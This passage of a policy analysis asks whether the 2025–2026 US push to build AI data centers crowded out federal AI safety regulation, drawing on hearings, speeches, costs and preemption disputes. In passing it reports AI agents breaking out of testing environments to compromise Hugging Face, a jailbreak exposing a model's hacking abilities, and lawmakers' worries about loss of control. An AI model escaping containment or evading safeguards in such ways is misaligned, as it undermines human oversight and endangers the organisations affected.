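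| April 1, Oversight subcommittee on economic growth, energy policy and regulation | Neil Chilson, Abundance Institute; Josh Levi, Data Center Coalition; Mark Mills, National Center for Energy Analytics; Tyson Slocum, Public Citizen | Yes, in the senior Democrat's opening statement |
| April 9, full Energy and Commerce Committee | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; Manish Bhatia, Micron; Alexandr Wang, Scale AI; David Turk, Columbia University | Yes, largely as a reason to beat China |

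The March hearing was mostly about the grid. *Congress Holds Hearing on Energy and AI Data Centers*, a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists four themes: rising demand, China, slow permitting and flexible use of power. Norris testified that the existing grid could support four or five projects the size of Stargate, a $500 billion data center venture, if new data centers used less power during a few peak hours. Members of both parties seemed to support increasing the power supply, but none announced a bill. Mintz expected Republicans to wait for the White House's action plan.

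The official transcript of the April 1 hearing, *America's AI Moonshot* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025), shows why it is hard to sort hearings into risk and infrastructure. The chairman, Eric Burlison, presented AI as a race to win and electricity as a main obstacle. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat, warned in his opening statement about deepfakes on the battlefield, AI-controlled nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. He also complained that the Trump administration had removed testing requirements meant to protect civil rights, and he called the choice between innovation and safeguards a "false dichotomy".

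But Frost then turned to the safeguards "relevant to our work on this Subcommittee", which were environmental, and spoke about electricity bills, diesel fumes and water. Chilson also connected building with regulation, but he used the hearing on power to argue against state regulation. He asked Congress to speed up permitting and to protect AI developers from conflicting state laws, and he treated the two as parts of one program.

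On April 9, Schmidt argued for more energy by describing how dangerous AI might become. According to Iyer's *Transcript* (2025), he told the committee that the industry thought superintelligence, or AI more intelligent than humans, could arrive within a decade, and that nobody was prepared for the implications. If China got there first, he said, the balance of power would change in ways no one could predict or manage. He mainly asked for energy of every kind, citing an estimate that data centers would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. On safety, he asked only for "light touch regulation around cyber and bio threats".

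Schmidt acknowledged the risks but argued that they made speed more important. Counting members' and witnesses' mentions of superintelligence would classify this testimony as attention to risk, although its practical conclusion was to build. Pallone raised the lack of guardrails, but his concerns were privacy, discrimination and false information, and he wanted a data privacy law as the basis of any AI regulation. Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, argued that the country could have both growth and safeguards.

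### How hearings can mislead

These five hearings are examples and do not establish a trend. A different selection could make attention seem to move the other way, for example from the April 2025 hearing on AI's power consumption to a September 2026 Senate hearing on automated AI research.

One reason is that committees work on the subjects assigned to them, so an energy subcommittee will discuss electricity even in a year when Congress is alarmed about AI. The Federal Bar Association notes that AI issues fall under more than two dozen committees, and that at least eight held hearings on them in the first half of 2025. Different committees held the two Senate hearings that R Street compares. Control of the Senate also passed from Democrats to Republicans between those hearings, which changed who chose the topics and most of the witnesses.

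Many AI hearings cover subjects other than frontier-model risks and data centers. Freshfields' *AI on the Hill* (2025) counted six significant AI hearings in April 2025, and the ones it describes covered data centers, schools, the security of medical devices, and antitrust. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute testified at three House hearings between April and June, which dealt with the Chinese developer DeepSeek, state and European regulation, and the government's own use of AI. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists four hearings in one week that September, including one on federal preemption of state AI laws. If hearings on frontier risks did become rarer in 2025, several subjects could have replaced them.

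Congress also examined AI's risks to children. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee both held hearings on the harms of AI chatbots, after news reports about risks to children. These committees are useful for comparison because they also held the 2023 hearings on AI rules and some of the 2025 hearings on power. The Judiciary Committee's later hearing was about a different kind of harm, not construction. Energy and Commerce dealt with children's safety and data centers on consecutive days in April 2025, which suggests that it could take up one subject without putting off the other.

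Whether to count chatbots as an AI risk depends on the question being asked. These hearings show a continuing willingness to regulate AI, because a duty to protect children from a chatbot can bind the same companies that build frontier models, but they do not show interest in testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Hearings don't always lead to laws, and the six oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 led to none on frontier safety. The United States did enact 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. One of the best known, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, targets intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

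The hearings on data centers did not lead to quick action either. In February 2026, a House Science subcommittee was still divided by party over faster permitting (Davidson, 2026, *Lawmakers split on speeding up data center permitting*). The committee's Democrats list three witnesses for the hearing, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Google and the University of California, Santa Barbara. *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress* (Davidson and Portuondo, 2026) reported the same week that congressional Republicans were far from settling on a strategy. Congress did not enact a permitting law until December 2026.

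Davidson and Portuondo also describe members of both parties introducing bills to protect households from higher electricity prices. One sponsor was Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who had been the senior Republican at the May 2023 hearing. These bills treat data centers as a source of harm rather than as something to build faster, so they are not evidence that infrastructure-first policy had captured Congress. They still took time that members could have spent on AI models.

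### Hearings on risk in the 119th Congress

The first strong counterexample came in June 2025, at a hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes members asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said no system should be released "until we know it's safe" and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. Jill Tokuda asked whether a government might lose control of its own AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI that automates AI research. Dusty Johnson, another Republican, suspected that the testimony had scared many of his colleagues.

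The hearing was officially about China, so a count of hearings by title would probably put it under national security. Transformer compared the mood with spring 2023 but described it as more grounded and likely to last. It also noted that Congress nonetheless seemed ready to pass a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium a few days later.

In some ways, members' questions about AI risk went further than witnesses' answers. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, praises much of the testimony by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, but criticizes him for passing up chances to explain the gravest dangers and emphasizing smaller ones. If that is right, witnesses were responsible for some of the lack of attention to risk in hearings.

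Some of Congress's attention to AI does not appear in lists of hearings. The Congressional Research Service's method, for example, would exclude the AI roundtable that a House subcommittee held on April 16, 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reprints an account in which the discussion turned to existential fears. The members' worries varied. One asked about chatbots and sensitive government data, another about pornographic images of real people, and a third about models that might refuse the military's orders on moral grounds.

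AI risks drew renewed and stronger attention in Congress after AI agents broke out of testing environments in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September the Senate was investigating OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported that dozens of lawmakers of both parties were promoting new proposals to regulate AI models, after years of limited action. This revival is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that data centers and power displaced AI risks from Congress's attention, because the country was still building data centers and their cost had become an election issue.

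### September 2026

When Congress returned from recess in mid-September, it faced urgent warnings about AI but had little agreement on whether or how to intervene, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Bipartisan talks on AI legislation were under way in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz had held his 2025 hearing on the AI race. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that the talks could advance that week and that OpenAI was their strongest supporter.

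The House moved faster on data center energy costs than on AI regulation. On September 15, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that members were debating AI regulation but that no vote on it was expected soon. The next day, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to shield households from the energy costs of data centers. Santaliz (2026) wrote in *House votes to curb AI data center costs* that the bill gave lawmakers a tangible response to a sensitive issue before the midterm elections.

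Also on September 16, Senator Bernie Sanders was due to host a private briefing on AI dangers for senators of both parties. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the speakers as the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident.

No safety bill appears to have been ready for the floor that day, so the vote on data center costs and the briefing on safety are weak evidence that data centers had crowded out safety. Gold and Wu describe a Congress without a consensus, and the Senate talks were unfinished. The cost bill may have reached a vote because it dealt with a single problem that voters could see on their monthly bills. R Street had predicted in 2025 that narrow measures would have the best chance in the short term.

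Two weeks later, on September 30, Hawley chaired a hearing on the risks of advanced AI in a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified that the leading companies were racing to automate AI research itself. His *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) puts the chance that they will succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. Hawley had worked on AI rules in 2023, electricity prices in early 2026 and loss of control over AI that autumn, so at least one senator took up electricity without abandoning AI risks.

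Interest in AI's harms continued after the election. In December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described the plans of Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027.

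## Why would building more mean regulating less?

A government can build and regulate at the same time, but leading advocates of construction in 2025 usually also wanted lighter AI regulation. They linked the two by arguing that any rule on developers would slow the United States in its race with China, that building at home makes AI safer, and that permitting rules and AI rules are both "red tape". Only the race argument gives much reason to avoid safety rules, and it is weak against rules that take developers little time to follow.

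### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance touched on all three arguments on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed summits on AI safety in Britain and South Korea. He told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States. He also went straight from the cost of complying with European privacy law to Europe's shortage of reliable power.

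Vance made a more careful claim near the end. As quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), he said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window" but that "focus matters", and that the focus now had to be on opportunity. He was openly recommending that attention shift away from safety. If officials' time is scarce, they have a reason to write fewer new rules, but hardly a reason to repeal old ones, since repeal also takes time.

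Business groups and free-market analysts liked the speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech's support for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try a new technology without asking permission first.

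Vance also objected to safety rules for a reason unrelated to construction. When a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, he said, politicians should ask whether the rule would protect the public or the incumbent. This is a fair question about licensing, but it is a weaker objection to rules that apply only to the largest companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, imposes some duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

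### The race with China

Senator Cruz gave a fuller version of the race argument. In Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Taken together, his statements that year amount to this:

1. The country that leads in AI will shape the world order, and a Chinese lead would risk an order built on surveillance and coercion.
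2. Leadership depends on how quickly companies innovate and how widely people adopt AI.
3. Rules on developers slow innovation and adoption, even mild rules such as testing and official guidance.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.
5. Congress should therefore avoid such rules.

Cruz argued for the first three premises but did not state the fourth, which the conclusion requires. When he discussed AI's dangers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he pointed to the Take It Down Act, his law on intimate deepfakes. Deepfakes do real harm, but they are not the kind of catastrophe one would have to weigh against losing to China.

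Cruz's evidence for the third premise was mostly historical. In his opening statement, transcribed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025), he recalled that Congress had regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s, when the American and European economies were about the same size. The American economy is now more than 50 percent larger. But Cruz attributed the difference to both technology and shale gas, and internet rules had nothing to do with shale gas. The European Union's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, so it cannot explain a gap that opened over three decades.

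The most direct reply to the race argument is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the law professor Gilad Abiri. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from near-term oversight. He argues that trading oversight for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers significantly, and arriving first adds more security than hasty release takes away.

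To assess whether a lead lasts, Abiri cites a popular chatbot ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and, in 2024, nearly twelve times its private AI investment. These figures are a problem for infrastructure-first policy in particular, because a huge advantage in computing had not produced a comfortable lead. However, they are old by the standards of AI, and a chatbot ranking is a rough guide to national power. A short lead can also be a reason to regulate less, because if the United States is only six months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by six months would eliminate the lead.

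Abiri relies largely on evidence from other industries to address whether rules slow developers. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992. In Britain, financial firms in a "regulatory sandbox", where they test products under supervision, won authorization 40 percent faster than usual. Both examples show that good design and enough staff can shorten a review, but not that review is a light burden. A ten-month wait would be very long in AI, and the sandbox was quicker because it gave firms an easier route through the ordinary process. Cruz proposed the same device as a form of deregulation. His SANDBOX Act, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, would let AI companies ask for two-year waivers from federal rules if they agreed in writing to reduce risks to health and consumers.

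Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. He follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford in blaming Europe's lag in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration and rigid labor markets.

The disagreement matters most on the last assumption, Cruz's unstated fourth premise. Abiri argues that a race without safeguards would give adversaries tools for disinformation, then put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and finally lead companies to deploy systems they cannot control. Someone who finds these dangers likely will accept some delay, while someone who thinks Chinese dominance is the greater danger will not, and neither side has a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

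Defenders of the race argument do not seem to have answered Abiri directly, but they could reply that a lead in AI may grow. Abiri himself cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, which argued that the first country to lead would gain compounding advantages. They could also reply that American rules bind only Americans. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote in January 2025 that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same to its own.

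China does regulate AI, as Abiri points out. It has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and a required security assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This undercuts Sacks's claim but also supports the view that approval before release can be slow.

Even if the race argument is correct, it does not show that building more requires weaker rules. In that argument, construction and deregulation are two means to the same end, and a government could choose one without the other.

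### Safety through building at home

The second argument is that domestic construction is a safety measure. Proponents reason that companies will build frontier models somewhere, and that a government can best protect and oversee the ones on its own territory. In Paris, Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries.

This is a good argument for building in the United States, but it does not support light regulation. A data center within its borders gives a government the power to set rules, but that power protects nobody until the government uses it. Building in the United States does not prevent theft either. In 2023 a hacker stole internal details of AI work from OpenAI, an American company.

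Former deputy energy secretary David Turk went further at the House hearing of April 9, 2025, calling for as many AI data centers as possible in the United States, especially for training frontier models. In *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony* and the full statement that follows it, he urged Congress to keep tax credits, grants and loans for new power, speed up permits for plants and power lines, and offer federal land to developers.

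Turk then argued that having the most advanced models in the United States would let the country put effective guardrails on them. Companies lack some of the expertise needed to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, while the government employs biological, chemical and nuclear experts, including some at the Energy Department's laboratories. These experts were already helping some companies with voluntary red-team tests, and Turk asked Congress to "make this a requirement". In his view, building domestically supports oversight because it puts the models within reach of the people best able to test them.

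Turk did not fully answer the race argument, because he did not estimate how long the required tests would take or what they would cost. His testimony also shows that compatible aims can compete for space, since only about two of its 15 pages deal with harms from AI and most of the rest is about electricity, the subject of the hearing.

One objection is that strict rules would drive developers abroad, leaving the United States without the data centers or the oversight. OpenAI made a version of this argument to the White House in March 2025. Anthropic also warned that developers might have to move overseas, but it blamed a lack of energy, and in the same submission it asked the government to build up its ability to assess powerful models quickly.

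### Two kinds of red tape

Politicians usually imply the third argument by the way they group issues. Cruz's May hearing treated infrastructure, hardware and software as parts of one "AI supply chain", with regulatory barriers to remove from each. The first item in the framework he released that September was "streamline permitting for AI infrastructure and empower entrepreneurial freedom". Altman had asked for both at the May hearing, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders Urge Congress for ‘Light-Touch’ AI Regulations*.

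The reasoning seems to be that government approvals slow AI down, and since permits and AI rules are both government approvals, anyone who wants fewer permits should also want fewer AI rules. But permits and AI rules apply to different things at different times.

| Rule | What it applies to | Could it delay construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental reviews and permits | The site | Yes |
| Approval to connect to the grid | The site's power supply | Yes, unless the developer supplies its own power |
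| Physical security standards | The building | Possibly, if they change the design |
| Reports on computing clusters | The owner of the chips | No |
| Reports on training and red-team tests | The developer | No |
| License to train | The training run | No, but a finished data center might sit idle |
| Review before release | The finished model | No, but sales start later |

Only security standards clearly belong to both groups. A rule on securing model weights might require stronger walls or separate networks, which are cheaper to include in a design than to add later. The other safety rules could slow construction only indirectly, by lowering the income investors expect from a model, which would lead them to fund fewer data centers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that modeling how regulation changes the demand for computing would require including investment,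 construction time and customer revenue, which its own model leaves out.

The delays that Turk described to the House had nothing to do with AI rules, so repealing safety rules would not have shortened them. Gas turbine makers had order backlogs beyond 2029. The head of the power company NextEra put the cost of a new gas plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt, three times what his company had paid for one completed in 2022. He did not expect new gas plants to help much before 2030.

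A better version of the red-tape argument is that rules grow over time. NEPA began in 1970 as a law of a few pages, and agencies and courts later made its reviews long and elaborate. Critics of that result might expect AI reporting to grow in the same way. Cruz seemed to have this in mind when he called even voluntary guidance "a wolf in sheep's clothing". The risk of such growth is a reason to give AI rules a narrow scope and firm deadlines, but it does not show that a short reporting duty is already a burden.

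### What safety rules cost developers

Evidence on cost is thin, and most of it is estimates made before a rule took effect. The lowest estimates are for reporting. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the think tank AEI, examines a reporting rule for frontier developers that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden. The official estimate was 333 hours of work in the first year, or about two months for one employee. AEI argued that officials underestimate such costs and asked three chatbots for estimates, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but even the highest is only a little over half of one employee's working year.

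SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It requires developers to publish reports on new frontier models, and the largest developers must include assessments of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that developers comply if they already publish this information in the documents they release with their models. The law should add little to these developers' costs, partly because they were already doing most of what it requires. California left out the more expensive duties in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, such as annual outside audits and safety procedures before training.

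European estimates are higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two, one of up to €400,000 for some types of system under the EU's AI Act and a 2021 estimate of up to 17 percent of a system's total cost. For a frontier model that costs $100 million to train, €400,000 is about half a percent of that cost, while 17 percent is $17 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would be a small fraction of frontier development costs, because only a few companies can train such models and they do so once or twice a year. That is plausible for paperwork, but the paper does not measure compliance costs.

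Safety tests also take up computing power that a company could use for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites data from Anthropic suggesting that about 6 percent of research computing went to safety in one week. The figure covers safety research in general rather than compliance with a rule, but it gives some idea of the baseline that a stricter testing duty might add to.

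The delays caused by regulation may matter more to AI companies than its financial cost. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. According to a commentary quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the review period was 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A month's delay is a real setback in a close race, though a company could use that time for its own tests.

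The same month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of vetted organizations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, turning the race argument against the Trump administration. However, the limits delayed a model release without delaying any construction.

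The lack of clear rules also hurt the industry. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported that case-by-case interventions were creating major uncertainty. In August the administration reportedly finalized its review framework but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Developers thus faced something close to the approval process that Cruz had warned against, with no published law setting out the requirements for approval.

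## Did the push to build cause safety regulation to stall?

The push to build explains only a small part of the stall in federal safety regulation. Safety bills had already failed in 2024, Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, and from mid-2025 a dispute over state AI laws hindered nearly every attempt to pass a federal law. In 2026 the White House resumed overseeing frontier models after one alarmed security officials, while continuing its building program.

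Displacement has four main rivals as an explanation. Each predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The push to build displaced safety rules | Safety duties weaken after the building program starts, most of all where they would slow construction, and recover only if building loses priority |
| Congress was already deadlocked | Safety bills fail before 2025 as well as after, over the same disputes |
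| Control of government changed | Policy changes soon after an inauguration or an election, whatever happens to construction |
| Companies lobbied and spent on elections | Policy follows what the biggest spenders ask for, and the government spares their products |
| Preemption blocked a deal | Federal bills fail over state laws, while states and federal agencies, which need no deal in Congress, go on making rules |

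### The bills that failed in 2024

Congress had a real chance to pass a modest AI safety law in 2024. In July, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill that would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill in September. Companies could easily have accepted both bills because testing would have stayed voluntary, but neither got a floor vote before that Congress ended. These failures are more informative than most about whether the push to build stalled safety regulation, because the bills had made it through committee and failed well before the AI Action Plan.

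In 2024, senators found it easier to agree on AI spending than on rules. That May, a bipartisan group led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy after nine private forums. The group called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense. On the risks of advanced models, they mostly asked committees to consider their options.

Disputes over preemption, liability and the powers of the testing institute continued after the change of Congress, and the failed Senate bill came back. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a House draft of June 2026 included text from the latest version of that bill, along with provisions on energy efficiency in data centers.

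An old deadlock explains why Congress passed nothing. It does not explain why the executive branch gave up duties that were already in force.

### The change of president and Senate

The 2024 election explains that loss much better. Trump campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress. Republicans put the promise in their party platform in July 2024, a year before the Action Plan, and Trump repealed the order on his first day in office.

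The Senate changed too. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, lost the chair of the Commerce Committee to Ted Cruz, who distrusted even voluntary guidance. A bill like hers now needed the help of a chairman who opposed its basic idea, and that would have been true without the push to build data centers.

But party control leaves much unexplained. Some of the senators most eager to regulate AI were Republicans, including Josh Hawley. And federal oversight started to return in June 2026, under the same president and a Republican Congress. If party control had decided everything, oversight should have stayed weak until at least January 2027.

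### Lobbying and election money

AI companies and their investors had the motive and the money to prevent regulation. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise unlimited sums) that started with $140 million to support "pro-AI candidates". Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

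The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after Trump had revoked the reporting duties and published the Action Plan, so its money cannot explain either decision. It may have discouraged members of Congress from supporting safety bills afterwards, as people who follow AI policy in Washington believe, but this is hard to confirm because there is no record of bills that members decided not to propose for fear of the super PAC.

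The AI industry's spending achieved little in the 2026 elections. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million of spending by super PACs allied with the industry and $44.4 million by groups that wanted more safety rules or opposed the power of AI companies. Brookings had written in July that the industry's critics had far less money, so their fundraising must have improved quickly. Many of the Democrats backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost their Illinois primaries in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026).

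The companies' influence also failed to protect their products. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was struggling by late June 2026, when some people in it wished for Biden-style rules again. OpenAI had to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, even though OpenAI's president was one of the super PAC's largest donors.

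Lobbying probably did more to prevent federal requirements than to win the companies relief from state laws, which they wanted most. They came closest to winning that relief in the summer of 2025.

### The fight over preemption

The R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states. Many Republicans wanted to stop these laws before deciding what a federal law should require. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

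Republicans used the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules require every provision of such a bill to affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on enforcing state laws affects neither. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition for broadband money. He added $500 million, which states could use for AI infrastructure, to a $42 billion federal program for internet access. States that wanted a share would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Opponents warned that the wording could also endanger grants that states had already won.

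Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz, then withdrew her support a day later. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

This vote is weak evidence of support for federal safety rules, because many senators were thinking of children, musicians and consumers in their own states. But it is evidence against the idea that the push to build displaced safety regulation. Cruz's condition offered infrastructure money in exchange for less regulation, and a Senate that put construction above everything else would have been more likely to accept it.

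Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December. Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Framework Would Ease Data Center Permitting* (2026) calls the order a win for tech industry leaders. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. It also brought back the broadband condition. States with such laws would lose access to part of the broadband program's remaining money, as far as existing law allowed.

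The order also told two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, but exempt those on child safety and, apart from general permitting reforms, on data center infrastructure. If the administration had attacked state AI laws mainly to speed up construction, it probably would not have exempted the ones that affect construction most directly.

Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* (2026) explains that the advisers' draft became the White House's National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) counts 27 recommendations in four pages and notes that the administration wanted to rely on existing agencies for oversight. In the framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It also asked Congress to speed up federal permits for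 AI infrastructure, including by loosening requirements for data centers that generate their own power, and to protect households from higher electricity bills.

The framework tied construction to deregulation more closely than any earlier proposal to Congress, but this did little at first to advance either aim. *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that House Republican leaders promised to act on the framework. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the whole proposal "dead-on-arrival in the Senate". He was also working with Hawley on a bill to make data centers supply their own power, so he had some interest in the infrastructure part.

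Republicans could not agree on permitting either. Five days after the White House published the framework, the House Judiciary Committee postponed a vote on Michael Baumgartner's bill to keep data center permits valid during lawsuits over environmental reviews. Thomas Massie, a Republican on the committee, had objected that "no industry deserves special treatment under the law". A source told the Washington Examiner that the delay was procedural. Either way, construction bills were stuck in the spring of 2026 along with safety bills. If the push to build were displacing safety regulation, we would expect the construction bills to move ahead.

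Efforts to preempt state AI laws did take up space on Congress's agenda that a safety bill might have used. In 2025, Republican leaders tried to add a halt on state AI laws to two of the year's most important bills, and no frontier safety bill got similar treatment. Meanwhile, California and New York adopted transparency laws for frontier developers, and IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that in 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits. As in the last row of the table, rules advanced where they didn't depend on a deal in Congress.

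### How federal oversight returned

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress traces the administration's change of course to this announcement. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

The order sets up a review in several steps:

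1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out or support cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
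5. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, so that they can fix weaknesses in important systems.

Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump ruled out reading the order as creating a licensing requirement. His general view of regulation had not changed, since he opened the order by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order concerns cyberattacks and does not set up tests for whether AI could help someone develop biological weapons or whether people could lose control of it.

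According to the James Madison Institute, CAISI had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, and more developers joined in the spring of 2026. Under the new order, however, the NSA decides which models the review covers, and CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. CAISI therefore lost some influence over testing in 2026, but to an intelligence agency that has no part in building data centers.

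Ten days later, on June 12, the administration went well beyond a voluntary review. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of the same model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. They were apparently reacting to a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could give anyone access to Fable's hacking abilities. The Commerce Department let the models return on July 1.

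The legal basis was weak. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, but according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, they are a strained fit for answers that a model has not yet written. A Biden administration rule would have created a category for model weights that the government could have used instead, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. Without that tool for controlling frontier models, the administration had to improvise a year later.

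After OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6, several observers concluded that the United States now effectively had a licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls it "de facto" licensing and notes that outsiders do not know which models the unpublished framework covers. Adam Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that had made the same argument, so his analysis and the think tank's should count as one opinion. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion in June. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to see the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

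Safety may not have been the only motive. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June directive came from concern about the model or hostility to the company. Personnel changes may also have mattered. David Sacks, the adviser most opposed to regulation, finished his term soon after the March framework, and a commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* saw the June order as a defeat for his side of the administration.

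The displacement explanation fails even if motives were mixed, because none of these accounts involves a slowdown in construction. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Brookings cites. But federal agencies kept offering loans and land for construction through the year.

Data centers may have helped the case for regulation. Brookings describes them as the most visible part of AI and therefore a proxy for public worries about jobs and daily life. In an NBC poll from early March, 57 percent of registered voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. People who had never thought about model testing could see data centers being built, and some of their anger reached Congress as a general demand to control AI companies.

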